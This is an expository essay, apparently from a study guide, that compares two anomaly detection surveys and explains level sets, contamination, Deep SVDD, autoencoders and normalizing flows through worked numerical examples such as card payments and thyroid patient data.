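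Even 30 entries have more than a billion subsets, so checking them all takes far too long, and practical versions search only some of them. The measure of simplicity may also be too insensitive to detect a few anomalies in a large data set, whereas nearest-neighbour techniques can fail when there are too many similar anomalies.

**Spectral** methods usually use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables along which the data vary most. Suppose a shop records the number of items and the total on each receipt, and items cost about €5 each. Almost all receipts then lie close to a line, so one number, the position along the line, describes each receipt well. A receipt for 8 items and €40 is on the line, while one for 2 items and €90 is far from it, although neither number is unusual by itself. The point on the line nearest to the €90 receipt is about 17.4 items and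 €86.90. The squared differences in items and euros average 123, compared with zero for the €40 receipt.

But a receipt for 100 items and €500 also scores zero, even if nobody has ever bought so much, because it lies exactly on the line. A detector that measures only the distance from the line misses this receipt. Other versions also measure how far along the line an observation lies.

The survey already describes neural networks that work in a similar way. A replicator network has as many outputs as inputs, with three hidden layers between them that compress each observation. An observation's anomaly score is the average squared difference between the input and the output, as in the receipt example, but the network can learn curves as well as straight lines. The survey cites papers on replicator networks from 2002 and on related "autoassociative" networks from as early as 1991. Researchers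 now call such networks autoencoders. The survey puts them under classification, far from the spectral techniques they resemble, so a student could easily miss the connection.

### Normal data on a ring

Near the end of the survey, Chandola and colleagues compare the families on three small drawings. In the first, the normal points form one tight cluster and a few anomalies lie far away. All six assumptions hold, so any of the families can detect the anomalies.

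In the second drawing, the normal points form many tight clusters arranged in a ring, and the anomalies lie inside the ring. As an invented example of what goes wrong, suppose 12 clusters of 50 points each are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, and one anomaly lies at the centre of the circle.

A statistical detector that fits a single Gaussian to all the points gives the anomaly the lowest anomaly score of any point, which is the worst possible result. The Gaussian peaks at the average position, which is the centre of the circle, where the anomaly lies. Its density there is about 2.7 times its density at the clusters. A one-class classifier may make a similar mistake by drawing one large circle around all the points, including the anomaly.

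Other techniques do better. A nearest-neighbour detector finds the anomaly easily, because the anomaly's fifth-nearest neighbour is about 9 units away, while for nearly all normal points that distance is less than 1 unit. A clustering technique should find it too. A statistical technique may succeed if it fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster, and a classifier may succeed if someone has labelled each cluster as a separate class.

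In the third drawing, a tight cluster of anomalies at the centre replaces the scattered ones. Suppose there are 50, spaced like the points in the other clusters. Each now has neighbours as close as any normal point does, so the nearest-neighbour detector misses them all. A clustering algorithm finds a thirteenth cluster. Chandola and colleagues conclude that both families of techniques will treat these anomalies as normal.

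Setting k = 50 could still reveal the anomalies. Each point has 49 others in its cluster, so its fiftieth-nearest neighbour is in another cluster, about 4.5 units away for a normal point and about 9 for an anomaly. But an analyst would choose k = 50 only after guessing how large the group of anomalies was.

Labels would help more, because if the detector trained only on the 12 normal clusters, every point at the centre would be about 9 units from the nearest training point, however many anomalies there were. Without labels, it is hard to say in what sense the central points are anomalies, since they could just as well be a thirteenth kind of normal behaviour. The survey draws them as squares and the normal points as circles, but a detector receives only the points' positions.

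### When anomalies outnumber normal data

The survey gives another example in which frequency is a poor guide to what is normal. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and during an outbreak it can produce more network traffic than all legitimate users combined. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 connections come from a worm and closely resemble one another. A detector given no labels would probably treat the worm's traffic as normal and flag some of the 3,000 legitimate connections.

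This is a problem for the detector rather than for the survey's abstract definition. Worm traffic doesn't conform to expected behaviour, however common it becomes. Many techniques rely on anomalies being rare, but the definition doesn't mention rarity.

For such cases, Chandola and colleagues recommend techniques that use labels, including those that train only on normal data. In the example, the administrator could train the detector on traffic from before the outbreak. But this works only if the training data are normal. *BAAF* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, notes that a manufacturing fault could affect all or most of the items while someone is collecting the training images. A detector trained on those images would treat the fault as normal and might flag fault-free items.

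### How useful are the assumptions?

Later experiments partly support using the survey's assumptions as guidelines. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets. They also made artificial versions of data sets that contained only one type of anomaly. On these, the best unsupervised method for a given type outperformed methods that had learned from labels. The pattern, according to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), is that nearest-neighbour and local-density methods suit anomalies that are unusual only relative to their surroundings, while methods based on projections or variance more reliably find anomalies that form clusters.

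The artificial anomalies made this a fairly easy test of the guidelines, because Han and colleagues generated each type from its definition. For local anomalies, for example, they drew points around the same centres as the normal data but with five times the variance. Real data sets are less tidy, but *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) found a similar division in them. LOF and three related methods formed a separate group and worked well on particular data sets. The study estimates that about a quarter of its data sets pose local problems of this kind.

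An analyst has to know what the anomalies are like before choosing a method. That may be possible for a bank with years of recorded fraud, but not for someone looking for a kind of failure that has never happened. *SetAD* (2025) makes a related criticism, that methods without labels depend on strong and often unstated assumptions about anomalies, though the survey does state them.

Some of the survey's assumptions are also more useful than others. An analyst can partly check the nearest-neighbour assumption, for example by looking for normal observations that have no close neighbours. The classification assumption is that some classifier can tell normal and anomalous data apart, and the spectral assumption is that the two look different after a suitable transformation. Both come close to assuming that the technique will work, and an analyst with no examples of anomalies can't test either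 in advance.

Even so, this seems a good way to teach a beginner. A student who has worked through the ring example will ask what assumptions a detector relies on before asking how accurate it is, and can predict some of its failures without running it. The repeated pattern of assumption, basic technique and variations also makes a very large literature manageable. The survey doesn't give the student a way to decide between two detectors that disagree when both sets of assumptions seem plausible. It compares techniques through argument and drawings, and includes no experiments of its own.

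### Collective anomalies and the call for a common framework

The published survey defines collective anomalies, such as the break-in recorded in the computer log, but doesn't explain how to detect them. Chandola and colleagues say that the techniques are very different and need a separate discussion. The omission is serious by their own account, because they also say that the interesting anomalies in most applications are complex, while most research on algorithms has dealt with simple ones.

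An extended technical report by Chandola and colleagues does have a chapter on the subject. One of the techniques it describes comes from a 2004 paper by Ye and uses a Markov chain, a model in which each event's probability depends only on the event before it. To score a sequence, the detector multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of each later step. It gives a high anomaly score to sequences with a low product.

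Suppose a user normally enters a name and then a password, but has to start again 5% of the time after a typing mistake. One failed attempt multiplies the probability of the session by 0.05, which is unremarkable. Ten failed attempts multiply it by about one in ten trillion. Each command is ordinary, but the sequence suggests that someone is guessing passwords.

This model bases each event's probability only on the event before it, so it can miss longer patterns. If ssh often follows a buffer overflow in the log, and ftp often follows ssh, the model gives the full sequence a fairly high probability, even if it has never occurred.

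*Anomaly Detection for Discrete Sequences* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a separate survey, covers this area more fully for sequences of symbols such as commands or DNA bases. It again begins by dividing the problem. A security analyst may want to know whether today's session differs from a user's past sessions, whether part of the last few months of activity looks unlike the rest, or whether a particular series of commands occurs more often than it should. These formulations need different techniques, though the survey shows how to adapt some techniques from one to another. The password example belongs to the third formulation if the analyst counts failed logins over a whole day, since an occasional failure is normal. The survey fills much of the gap for sequences of symbols, but not for images or networks.

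Dividing the problem this way makes each part easier to teach, but it doesn't explain what the parts have in common. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) calls the 2009 definition a step towards more formal ones, which seems fair. Chandola and colleagues end by complaining that research had proceeded "without relying on a unified notion of anomalies", which made the problem very difficult to understand theoretically. They suggest that future work could unify the techniques' assumptions in one statistical or machine-learning framework. The only attempt they cite is a limited one from 1997, in which Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng related distance-based anomalies to statistical ones for two-variable data. Ruff and colleagues later took up the task on a much larger scale, and Myles, Baugh and colleagues derive several existing methods from another common framework in *A Principled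 Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026).

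## How does the 2021 review define an anomaly, and what must be assumed to use the definition?

Ruff and colleagues first define an anomaly much as the statisticians do, as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They then replace "concept of normality" and "considerably" with mathematical objects, because both terms are vague.

The concept of normality becomes the law of normality, or P+. This is the true distribution of normal observations in a given task, as opposed to anyone's estimate of it. Its density at a point x is p+(x). "Considerably" becomes a threshold on that density, written τ (the Greek letter tau). An observation x is an anomaly if

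p+(x) ≤ τ

In the card example, P+ is the bell curve centred on €40, and the middle threshold corresponds to a density of 0.0054 per euro. Unlike Hawkins's definition, this one doesn't require suspicion or mention what caused the payment.

Choosing τ directly is hard because few people could say whether a density of 0.0054 per euro is small. Ruff and colleagues instead require anomalies to have a small total probability, α, under P+. The analyst chooses α, which determines the threshold τ.

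### The smallest region that holds most of the probability

For a given α, the normal region is the density level set C_α, the smallest region with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α = 5%, C_α is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, where the density is above 0.058.

The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95% of the probability, but it is 4.08 units long instead of 3.92. The density is 0.026 at its right end and 0.086 at its left end. If the analyst cuts a thin strip from the right and adds one about a third as wide on the left, the interval gets shorter but still holds 95%. The analyst can keep shortening the interval this way until the density is the same at both ends. The same argument works with any number of variables, so the smallest region is the set of points where the density is above a single threshold. This region may be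 in several pieces if the density has several peaks.

The region should be small because anomalies that fall inside it go undetected. A region that covered every possible payment would cause no false alarms, but it would also include every fraud.

According to *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025), the level set is the only smallest region if the distribution has a density with an upper limit. The density also seems to need a further property, that it isn't flat at the threshold. For example, if normal observations are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, every interval of length 0.95 within that range holds 95% of the probability, and no density threshold separates one of them from the rest of the range.

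### Estimating the threshold from data

People know P+ in only a few settings, such as those governed by certain laws of physics. Sometimes they can decide what is normal, as legislators do. Otherwise they have to estimate P+ from past observations.

The bank would first estimate the density at each past payment, then choose the largest threshold that leaves a share 1 − α of those densities above it. With 20 past payments and an α of 10%, 18 densities must be above the threshold, so the threshold is just below the third-lowest density. The bank would then flag any new payment with a density at or below the threshold.

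In the version of the review that Ruff and colleagues posted online, the formula for this step must contain a mistake. It takes the smallest threshold that leaves enough payments above it (an infimum), but if every past payment has a positive estimated density, that threshold is zero and the detector would flag almost nothing. The formula should take the largest such threshold (a supremum) instead.

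The estimate can also go wrong because a kernel compares each past payment with all past payments, including itself, which makes past payments look more normal than new ones. Hyndman and colleagues correct for this by leaving each observation out when they calculate its density. The threshold is also hard to estimate when α is very small. With 500 past observations and an α of 0.1%, it should exclude half an observation, so the data provide almost no information about where to put it. Hyndman and colleagues fit a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to the highest anomaly scores and extrapolate from it. The result then depends on whether the curve has the right shape.

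Ruff and colleagues add that estimating the density usually takes more data than any other way of finding the level set. The density determines the level sets for every α, but a detector needs only one, so some methods estimate a single level set directly.

### Choosing what counts as normal

The definition works with any P+, so somebody has to choose one. The choice often depends on context. For contextual anomalies, such as the $1,000 shopping bill in July, Ruff and colleagues replace p+(x) with p+(x | t), the density of x given a context t.

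For collective anomalies, the 2021 review uses the joint density of the whole group or sequence. In the heart trace from the 2009 survey, each low value is common, but a long run of them has a low joint density. The survey's three types of anomaly therefore all follow from one rule, applied to three kinds of distribution. This partly provides the common framework that Chandola and colleagues called for.

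The analyst still has to choose the context. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, looked for unusual medical decisions in hospital records, because some of them might be errors. Valko compared each decision with those for past patients in a similar condition, because a detector with one distribution for all the data would mostly find patients with rare diseases or unusual symptoms. For example, a dose may be ordinary for patients in general but far too high for a young one. *Out of Context* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for still using a single distribution for all operating conditions.

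In other cases, researchers choose P+ by deciding which kinds of object to count as normal. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues mention an astronomical study of transients, objects that brighten for a limited time. The study counted every transient as an anomaly unless it was one of four listed types of supernova. Changing the list could change whether an object counts as an anomaly, even if the data stayed the same.

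### Assumptions about where the anomalies are

The definition is useful only if normal observations concentrate in a small part of the space of possible observations. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. Normal values can still be unbounded, as they are in a Gaussian distribution. The assumption fails for some data, such as eight-letter passwords that a program generates completely at random. Every string is equally likely, so no small set of strings contains most of the passwords.

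A detector also depends on an assumption about P−, the distribution of anomalies, even though P− doesn't appear in the definition. If the bank knew both distributions, it would miss the fewest frauds at any given false alarm rate by flagging payments with a low ratio p+(x) / p−(x). *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) sets up the problem this way and notes that the density of future anomalies is unknown.

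The usual workaround is to assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed, meaning equally likely everywhere in the data space. Then p− is a constant, and the ratio ranks observations in the same order as p+ alone. A threshold on p+ is therefore the best possible rule if anomalies are uniform, but it may not be otherwise. According to Ruff and colleagues, kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine both rely on this assumption implicitly. The assumption also requires a bounded data space, since no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite range.

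In the card example, if frauds are uniformly distributed, a thief is as likely to spend €2 as €65. The €2 payment is then more suspicious, because the cardholder makes such payments less often. Now suppose that the amounts thieves spend follow a Gaussian with an average of €90 and a standard deviation of €20. The density of frauds is then about five times that of genuine payments at €65, but only about 1/23 of it at €2. The €65 payment is now more suspicious, although P+ is the same.

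A bank with good records of past frauds could use them to estimate P−. Ruff and colleagues say that a more informed assumption can improve detection if it is accurate, as it may be when engineers know how a machine typically fails. If the assumption is wrong, the detector may miss unexpected kinds of anomaly.

### Noise, contamination and two meanings of "semi-supervised"

So far we have assumed that the past observations are a clean sample from P+. Real data often contain noise, which makes the normal region look larger than it is. Suppose that true temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The readings then have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the interval that holds 95% of them extends 9.8 degrees on either side of the average instead of 5.9.

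The data may also contain anomalies that nobody has noticed. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of such data as a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P+ + η P−

where η (eta) is the contamination rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 past payments are unnoticed frauds, so η is 2%, and the bank sets α at 5%. The threshold excludes the 50 payments with the lowest density. If these include all 20 frauds, they include only 30 of the 980 genuine payments, so the false alarm rate is 3.1% rather than 5%. If the frauds are all for similar amounts, however, their density may be high enough for the detector to treat them as normal. The bank can make the detector more robust by raising α, usually at the cost of more false alarms.

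The two reviews use "semi-supervised" differently, which partly reflects different views of how clean the data are. The 2009 survey treats training on data labelled normal as a separate setting, but Ruff and colleagues think that people can rarely be sure of such labels. They argue that in practice the analyst assumes that most of the training data are normal, which is also the assumption behind unsupervised methods.

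| Training data | Term in the 2009 survey | Term in the 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Unsupervised | Unsupervised |
| Only observations labelled normal | Semi-supervised | In effect unsupervised |
| Mostly unlabelled, with a few labelled examples | None | Semi-supervised |
| Everything labelled | Supervised | Supervised |

The 2021 usage is closer to that of machine learning in general, where "semi-supervised" means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, as in Valko's thesis. Both meanings are still in use. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* uses the term as the 2009 survey does, while *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* uses it for training with some known anomalies. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) mentions both and calls the situation confusing. The difference matters when comparing published results, because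 one "semi-supervised" detector may have been trained with real anomalies and another without any.

### Dogs, rare cats and new breeds

The density of an observation also depends on the features that describe it, so Ruff and colleagues add two types of anomaly to the older three. A low-level sensory anomaly is unusual in its details, like a cut in a carpet or a typo. A semantic anomaly is unusual in its meaning, like a picture of a dog among pictures of cats or a news article posted under the wrong topic.

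Semantic anomalies are difficult to detect because they can look normal in the raw data. Pixel by pixel, a white cat may be closer to a white dog than to a black cat, so a detector that compares pixels might give the dog a fairly high density. It would do better with features such as whiskers, slit pupils and the shape of the snout, but learning such features without labels is hard. By choosing the features, the analyst also partly chooses which observations will count as anomalies.

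Ruff and colleagues also use cats to explain a distinction that some researchers make between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If P+ is the distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it comes from P+ but has low probability. A new breed of cat is a novelty because P+ has changed.

People usually want to treat the three differently. They may investigate an anomaly, discard an outlier as noise and update the detector after a novelty. Chandola and colleagues note that analysts typically add novel patterns to the model of normal behaviour after detecting them. But a dog, a LaPerm and a new breed can all have a low density, and the density doesn't show which is which. Ruff and colleagues call all of them anomalies because essentially the same methods detect them. This is reasonable for detection,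 but someone still has to find out which kind the detector has flagged before deciding what to do about it.

### A worked example with thyroid patients

Ruff and colleagues show how they would make several of these choices on a dataset of 3,772 patient records with six measurements each. The anomalies are the 93 records (2.5%) of patients with a thyroid disorder. They use 60% of the records for training, 10% for validation (choosing the detector's settings) and 30% for the final test.

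Their detector is a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Its setting ν (nu) corresponds roughly to α and approximately controls the false alarm rate. They choose a high value, 0.15, because missing a disease is worse than doing a second test.

They also base this value on an assumption that about 12% of the population is at risk, citing the American Thyroid Association's website, and go a little higher to allow for contamination. The association's *Quick Facts About Thyroid Disease* (2026) gives a similar figure, but for the share of the US population that will develop any thyroid condition during their lifetime. The association estimates that 20 million Americans have a thyroid disease now, which is about 6% of the population. The frequency of a disease doesn't determine how many healthy patients a clinic can afford to retest, so the argument about costs is a better reason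 for a high ν.

The width of the kernel is another choice. Ruff and colleagues try 11 widths and keep the one with the highest AUC on the validation set, which includes nine labelled anomalies. This tuning requires labels, even though the detector is trained without them.

The best AUC is at first 83.9%, which Ruff and colleagues present as a sign that someone forgot to rescale the measurements. If one measurement ranges from 0 to 200 and another from 0 to 2, the wider one dominates the distance between patients, and the detector can miss a patient who is unusual only in the narrower one. After they rescale each measurement by its median and the range of its middle half, which a few extreme values hardly affect, the best AUC rises to 98.6%.

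On the test set, the detector has an AUC of 99.2%, a false alarm rate of 14.8% and a miss rate of zero. But the test set has only about 28 anomalies, and a detector that misses 10% of anomalies in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 28.

These rates also imply that most alarms are false. Among 1,000 such patients, about 25 would have the disorder, and the detector would flag them all. It would also flag 14.8% of the other 975, or about 144 people. Only 25 of the 169 flagged patients, about one in seven, would have the disorder.

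A clinic might prefer a stricter threshold. An AUC of 99.2% means that, on average, 0.8% of healthy patients score higher than a patient with the disorder. At most four of the 28 cases can have more than 5% of healthy patients scoring above them, because five such cases would be enough to push the average above 0.8%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would therefore still catch at least 24 cases, and false alarms in the test set would fall from about 163 to 55. Nearly a third of flagged patients would then have the disorder. Doctors would have to decide whether this improvement justifies missing up to four diagnoses.

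The label "normal" also depends on a choice. The data come from ODDS, an online collection of data sets for testing outlier detectors. The original records put patients into three classes: normal, hyperfunction (an overactive thyroid) and subnormal functioning. In ODDS, only hyperfunction counts as an outlier, because it is "a clear minority class", so patients with subnormal functioning are labeled normal. If the detector flags one of them, the test records a false alarm, even though the warning would probably be useful to a doctor.

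Other collections label the same original records differently. OpenML's *Annthyroid* (2017) counts both disorders as anomalies, which gives 534 anomalies in 7,200 records, or 7.4%. LMU Munich's *Annthyroid* also counts both. The same patient, with the same six measurements, can therefore be normal in one benchmark and an anomaly in another. All the records come from patients referred to a clinic, so even the normal class may not represent the general population.

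### A template for definitions

Classifying an observation with Ruff and colleagues' formula first requires choosing P+, α and the features. Using it on real data also requires assumptions about P− and contamination. It is therefore better to think of the formula as a template to fill in for each application than as a general definition of an anomaly.

Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, similarly argue that what separates anomalies from normal data depends on the application. But they think many applications have enough in common to share methods and tests, although experts in each field must still identify what the application requires. For example, they would group autonomous driving with power grids, because both involve sequences of data, need immediate detection and often have known patterns of failure. They would group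 astronomy with quality control for medical databases, because both involve searching for unknown kinds of anomaly and don't need immediate detection.

The template still improves on the 2009 survey, which left similar choices to the analyst but had no common notation for them. For example, two doctors who disagree about whether an underactive thyroid is an anomaly have chosen different versions of P+, and neither more data nor a better algorithm will resolve their disagreement. If they agree on P+ but disagree about a borderline patient, they may have chosen different values of α, which they can discuss in terms of missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. If they agree on both, they can only be disagreeing about the estimated density, and more data could help.

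## How does the 2021 review connect classical and deep methods?

Once a bank or a clinic has decided what counts as normal, it still has to find the normal region from data. Researchers had proposed dozens of ways to do this by 2021, and Ruff and colleagues show that more than 30 of them fit one formula. In each case, training means choosing the detector's settings, written θ (theta), to make this quantity as small as possible:

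(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + penalty

Here x_1 to x_n are the training observations. Each y_i is a label, +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous, which unsupervised methods ignore. A method consists of five choices:

- The model f gives each observation a number. In the card example, this is the density of the bell curve.
- The loss ℓ turns that number into a cost. The bank uses the negative logarithm, so a payment with a low density costs a lot.
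- The feature map φ (phi) turns the raw data into what the model compares. The bank uses the amount as it is, while other methods use a kernel or a neural network.
- Regularization is the penalty, or any other restriction that rules out useless solutions.
- The inference mode is either to keep the single best θ or, in Bayesian methods, to average over many plausible ones. With only five past payments, for instance, the true spread could be much larger than the observed one, so a Bayesian detector would be slower to flag a €70 payment.

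Suppose the bank's past payments average €40 with a standard deviation of €10. For a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, the formula's average value over those payments is 3.72. It rises to 4.53 if the curve's standard deviation is €5, to 4.04 if it is €20, and to 4.22 if the curve is centred on €50 instead. Minimising the formula gives the same curve the bank got by calculating the average and standard deviation.

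Much of machine learning fits a formula this general, so it would be easy to read too much into it. It is more useful as a way to compare methods one part at a time. The three main families each have shallow and deep versions, which differ mainly in the feature map:

| Family | Raw data | Kernel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | Smallest sphere | SVDD | Deep SVDD |
| Reconstruction | PCA | Kernel PCA | Autoencoder |
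| Density | Gaussian | Kernel density estimate | Normalizing flow |

Comparing methods in this way can suggest new ones. For example, researchers had already extended the kernel sphere to use several spheres and to use labelled anomalies, and they later extended the deep version in the same two ways.

### From a small sphere to Deep SVDD

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data. The simplest boundary is a sphere with centre c and radius r. The model f(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r² is negative when the point x is inside the sphere and positive when it is outside.

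The sphere has to be small for the same reason as the level set, and Ruff and colleagues derive a penalty on its size from the risk of missing anomalies. A normal observation outside the sphere has a loss of ‖x − c‖² − r², and an anomaly inside it has a loss of r² − ‖x − c‖². The total risk is the average loss over normal observations plus ν (nu) times the average loss over anomalies.

The bank can estimate the cost for normal observations from its past payments. It has no anomalies to average over, so it assumes that they are spread uniformly over the data space. The chance that an anomaly falls inside the sphere is then the sphere's share of the total volume, and an anomaly inside costs at most r². The average cost is therefore at most r² times that share, which can't be more than r². Using r² in place of the unknown cost, and dividing everything by ν, gives

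r² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖x_i − c‖² − r²)

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, fits a small sphere around the data. Keeping the sphere small is a way to miss fewer anomalies, provided the anomalies are spread out.

The derivation doesn't determine how small the sphere should be, because r² is a very loose upper bound on the average penalty for missed anomalies. Suppose payments can range from €0 to €1,000 and the sphere, which in one dimension is an interval, runs from €20 to €60. The average penalty is then 10.7, but r² is 400.

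In practice, ν determines the size of the sphere. With 20 past payments and ν at 10%, νn is 2. Reducing r² by 1 lowers the objective by 1 but adds ½ for each payment already outside. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the objective while fewer than two payments are outside, and expanding it does so when more than two are. The best sphere leaves out at most two of the 20, so ν roughly controls the false alarm rate, as in the thyroid example.

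A sphere around the raw data fits well only if the points form a round cloud. SVDD can instead use a kernel to map the data to feature vectors and draw the sphere around those. With a Gaussian kernel, an observation is inside the sphere if its weighted similarity to certain training observations is high enough, so the boundary in the original space can curve or split into several pieces. It could follow the 12 clusters in the ring example and leave out the anomaly at the centre. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD is also equivalent to the one-class support vector machine.

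Kernel methods become slow with large data sets, because the work grows at least with the square of the number of observations. They also depend on someone choosing a good kernel, which is hard for images. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, therefore replaced the kernel with a neural network and called the result Deep SVDD. The simpler of their two versions has no radius. It trains the network to minimise

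(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

The anomaly score of a new observation is the squared distance between the network's output for it and c. To map all the training images close to c, the network has to rely on what they have in common. But the objective doesn't push anomalies away from c, so the method depends on the network producing different outputs for them.

### Why the network can collapse

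Deep SVDD can minimize its training objective without learning to detect anomalies. If the network maps every input to the center c, the average distance to c is zero, but every anomaly also gets a score of zero. The 2018 paper calls this hypersphere collapse.

For example, suppose a network with one weight outputs wx + b for a payment x, c is 3, and the training payments are €30, €40 and €50. If w is 0 and b is 3, the network outputs 3 for every payment, including one of €400.

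Without the constant b, called a bias term, the output is wx and can't be 3 for all three payments. The best w is 0.072, which gives outputs of 2.16, 2.88 and 3.60. A €400 payment now gives an output of 28.8 and scores 666, and a €2 payment scores 8.2, while the training payments all score less than 1.

Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all bias terms from the network. They also prove that two other features make collapse possible:

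- If training can move c, it can set every weight to zero and put c wherever the output then is. They instead take the network's starting weights from an autoencoder that they have already trained, and fix c at the average output the network gives with those weights.
- Some networks pass each sum through a function with an upper limit, such as 1. A large enough weight can hold the result close to that limit for every input, and it then works like a bias term. They recommend functions without such a limit, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

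These rules limit what the network can learn, and they don't cover every case. If a measurement, such as a border pixel that is always white, never varies in the training data, the network can use it as a bias term. Other remedies include keeping a pretrained network fixed, penalising outputs that vary too little, and training on some anomalies as well.

### From PCA to autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA), a reconstruction method used in the shop receipts example, scores an observation by compressing it, rebuilding it, and measuring the squared error between the original and the rebuilt version.

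Textbooks often introduce PCA as a search for the direction in which the data vary most. The same direction also gives the smallest reconstruction error, because each point's squared distance from the origin is fixed, and whatever part of it PCA doesn't keep is error. For example, the point (3, 1) has a squared distance of 10 from the origin. If PCA keeps only the diagonal y = x, it keeps 8 of this and loses the other 2.

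PCA works badly if the data follow a curve. Suppose normal points lie on y = x², with x spread evenly from −2 to 2. Then x and y are uncorrelated, and y has the larger variance (1.42, compared with 1.33 for x), so PCA with one component keeps y and replaces x with its average, 0. The normal point (2, 4) has a squared error of 4, while (0, 4), which is far from the curve, has an error of zero.

An autoencoder replaces PCA's two linear steps with neural networks. The encoder compresses an observation into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the observation from that code. For data on the curve y = x², the encoder could store x and the decoder could return (x, x²). The point (2, 4) would then have an error of zero, while (0, 4) would be rebuilt as (0, 0), a squared error of 16. If both networks are linear, the best autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA.

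Autoencoders are less likely than Deep SVDD to collapse, because they measure error by comparing the reconstruction with the original input. If the code were always the same, the decoder could do no better than return the average observation, which is usually a poor reconstruction. The bigger danger is that an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies too well. If the code is as large as the input, the network can copy everything, including anomalies. Without labelled anomalies, it is hard to decide how much to compress. One alternative is a denoising autoencoder, which receives inputs with added noise and learns to return the clean versions.

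Some clustering methods are also reconstruction methods. The k-means algorithm describes each observation by the nearest of k typical points, so its reconstruction error is the squared distance to that point. The 2009 survey covered clustering, spectral methods and replicator networks separately. The 2021 review presents them all as reconstruction methods, so a student can see that they differ only in what information they keep about each observation.

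### From the bell curve to normalizing flows

Density methods start with the Gaussian. With several variables, a Gaussian also models how they vary together. A kernel density estimate is more flexible, but the number of observations it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of variables.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to turn the data into something with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Every step must be reversible, so the network can't discard anything. The density of the data is then

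p(x) = p_z(φ(x)) × |det J(x)|

where p_z is the density of the simple distribution. The last factor, the size of the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the network stretches the space around x. With one variable it is just the slope of φ.

A logarithm is a simple flow. Suppose the logarithms of a shopper's payments are Gaussian, with an average of ln 40 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Payments of €20 and €80 are equally far from the average on this scale, because one is half of €40 and the other is double. But the slope of the logarithm is 1/20 at €20 and only 1/80 at €80. Multiplying the Gaussian density by the slope gives a density of 0.0017 per euro at €20 and 0.0004 at €80, so the €80 payment gets the higher anomaly score. A real flow has many such steps, and training adjusts them.

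Unlike many deep models, a flow gives an exact density. But the determinant can take a lot of computation, so designers use layers whose determinant is easy to calculate. A flow also has as many outputs as inputs, which is awkward for images because the number of pixels is far larger than the number of ways normal images vary.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, prove that one kind of flow is also a form of Deep SVDD. In a uniformly scaling flow, the determinant is the same everywhere. If the simple distribution is a Gaussian centred on c, with a variance of ½ in each direction, training the flow means minimising

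(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − ln |det J|

The average distance is the same as in Deep SVDD. The new term prevents collapse, because a network that mapped every input to one point would make the determinant zero, and −ln 0 is infinite.

The network with one weight has determinant w, so it can have its bias term back without collapsing. For payments of €30, €40 and €50, the best settings are now w = 0.087 and b = −0.46. In this small case, Deep SVDD with the right penalty ranks payments exactly as the bank's original method does, using a bell curve with an average of €40 and a standard deviation of €8.20.

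Abu Zaid and colleagues also found that replacing the ordinary flows in existing image detectors with such flows made the results better and more stable. Their proof doesn't cover most Deep SVDD networks, because those networks discard information and so aren't reversible.

### Where the families meet

Reconstruction and density estimation also meet when both use a kernel. Kernel PCA looks for the main directions among feature vectors instead of raw observations, and its anomaly score is the error in that feature space. Now suppose it keeps no directions at all and describes every observation by one typical vector, the average of the training vectors. With a Gaussian kernel k, which gives a similarity of 1 between an observation and itself, the squared error for x is

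1 − 2 × (1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) + a constant

The sum in the middle is the average similarity of x to the training data, which is the kernel density estimate before rescaling. The error is therefore large exactly where the estimated density is low, and the two methods rank observations in the same order.

The kernel from the card example gives payments €10 apart a similarity of 0.61. With past payments of €30, €40 and €50, the constant is 0.63. A €40 payment has an average similarity of 0.74 to these payments, so its error is 0.16. A €90 payment has an average similarity of almost zero, so its error is 1.63.

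SVDD is closely related, because its centre is a weighted average of the training vectors. If ν is 1, all the weights are equal, and SVDD also ranks observations by the kernel density estimate. A method's family may therefore depend on how someone chose to describe it.

### Neighbours and random cuts

Nearest-neighbour methods and isolation forests don't fit the formula, because they don't minimise a loss. A basic nearest-neighbour detector only stores past observations until a new one arrives. The experiments in the 2018 paper didn't include the local outlier factor because such methods "do not learn a model of normality".

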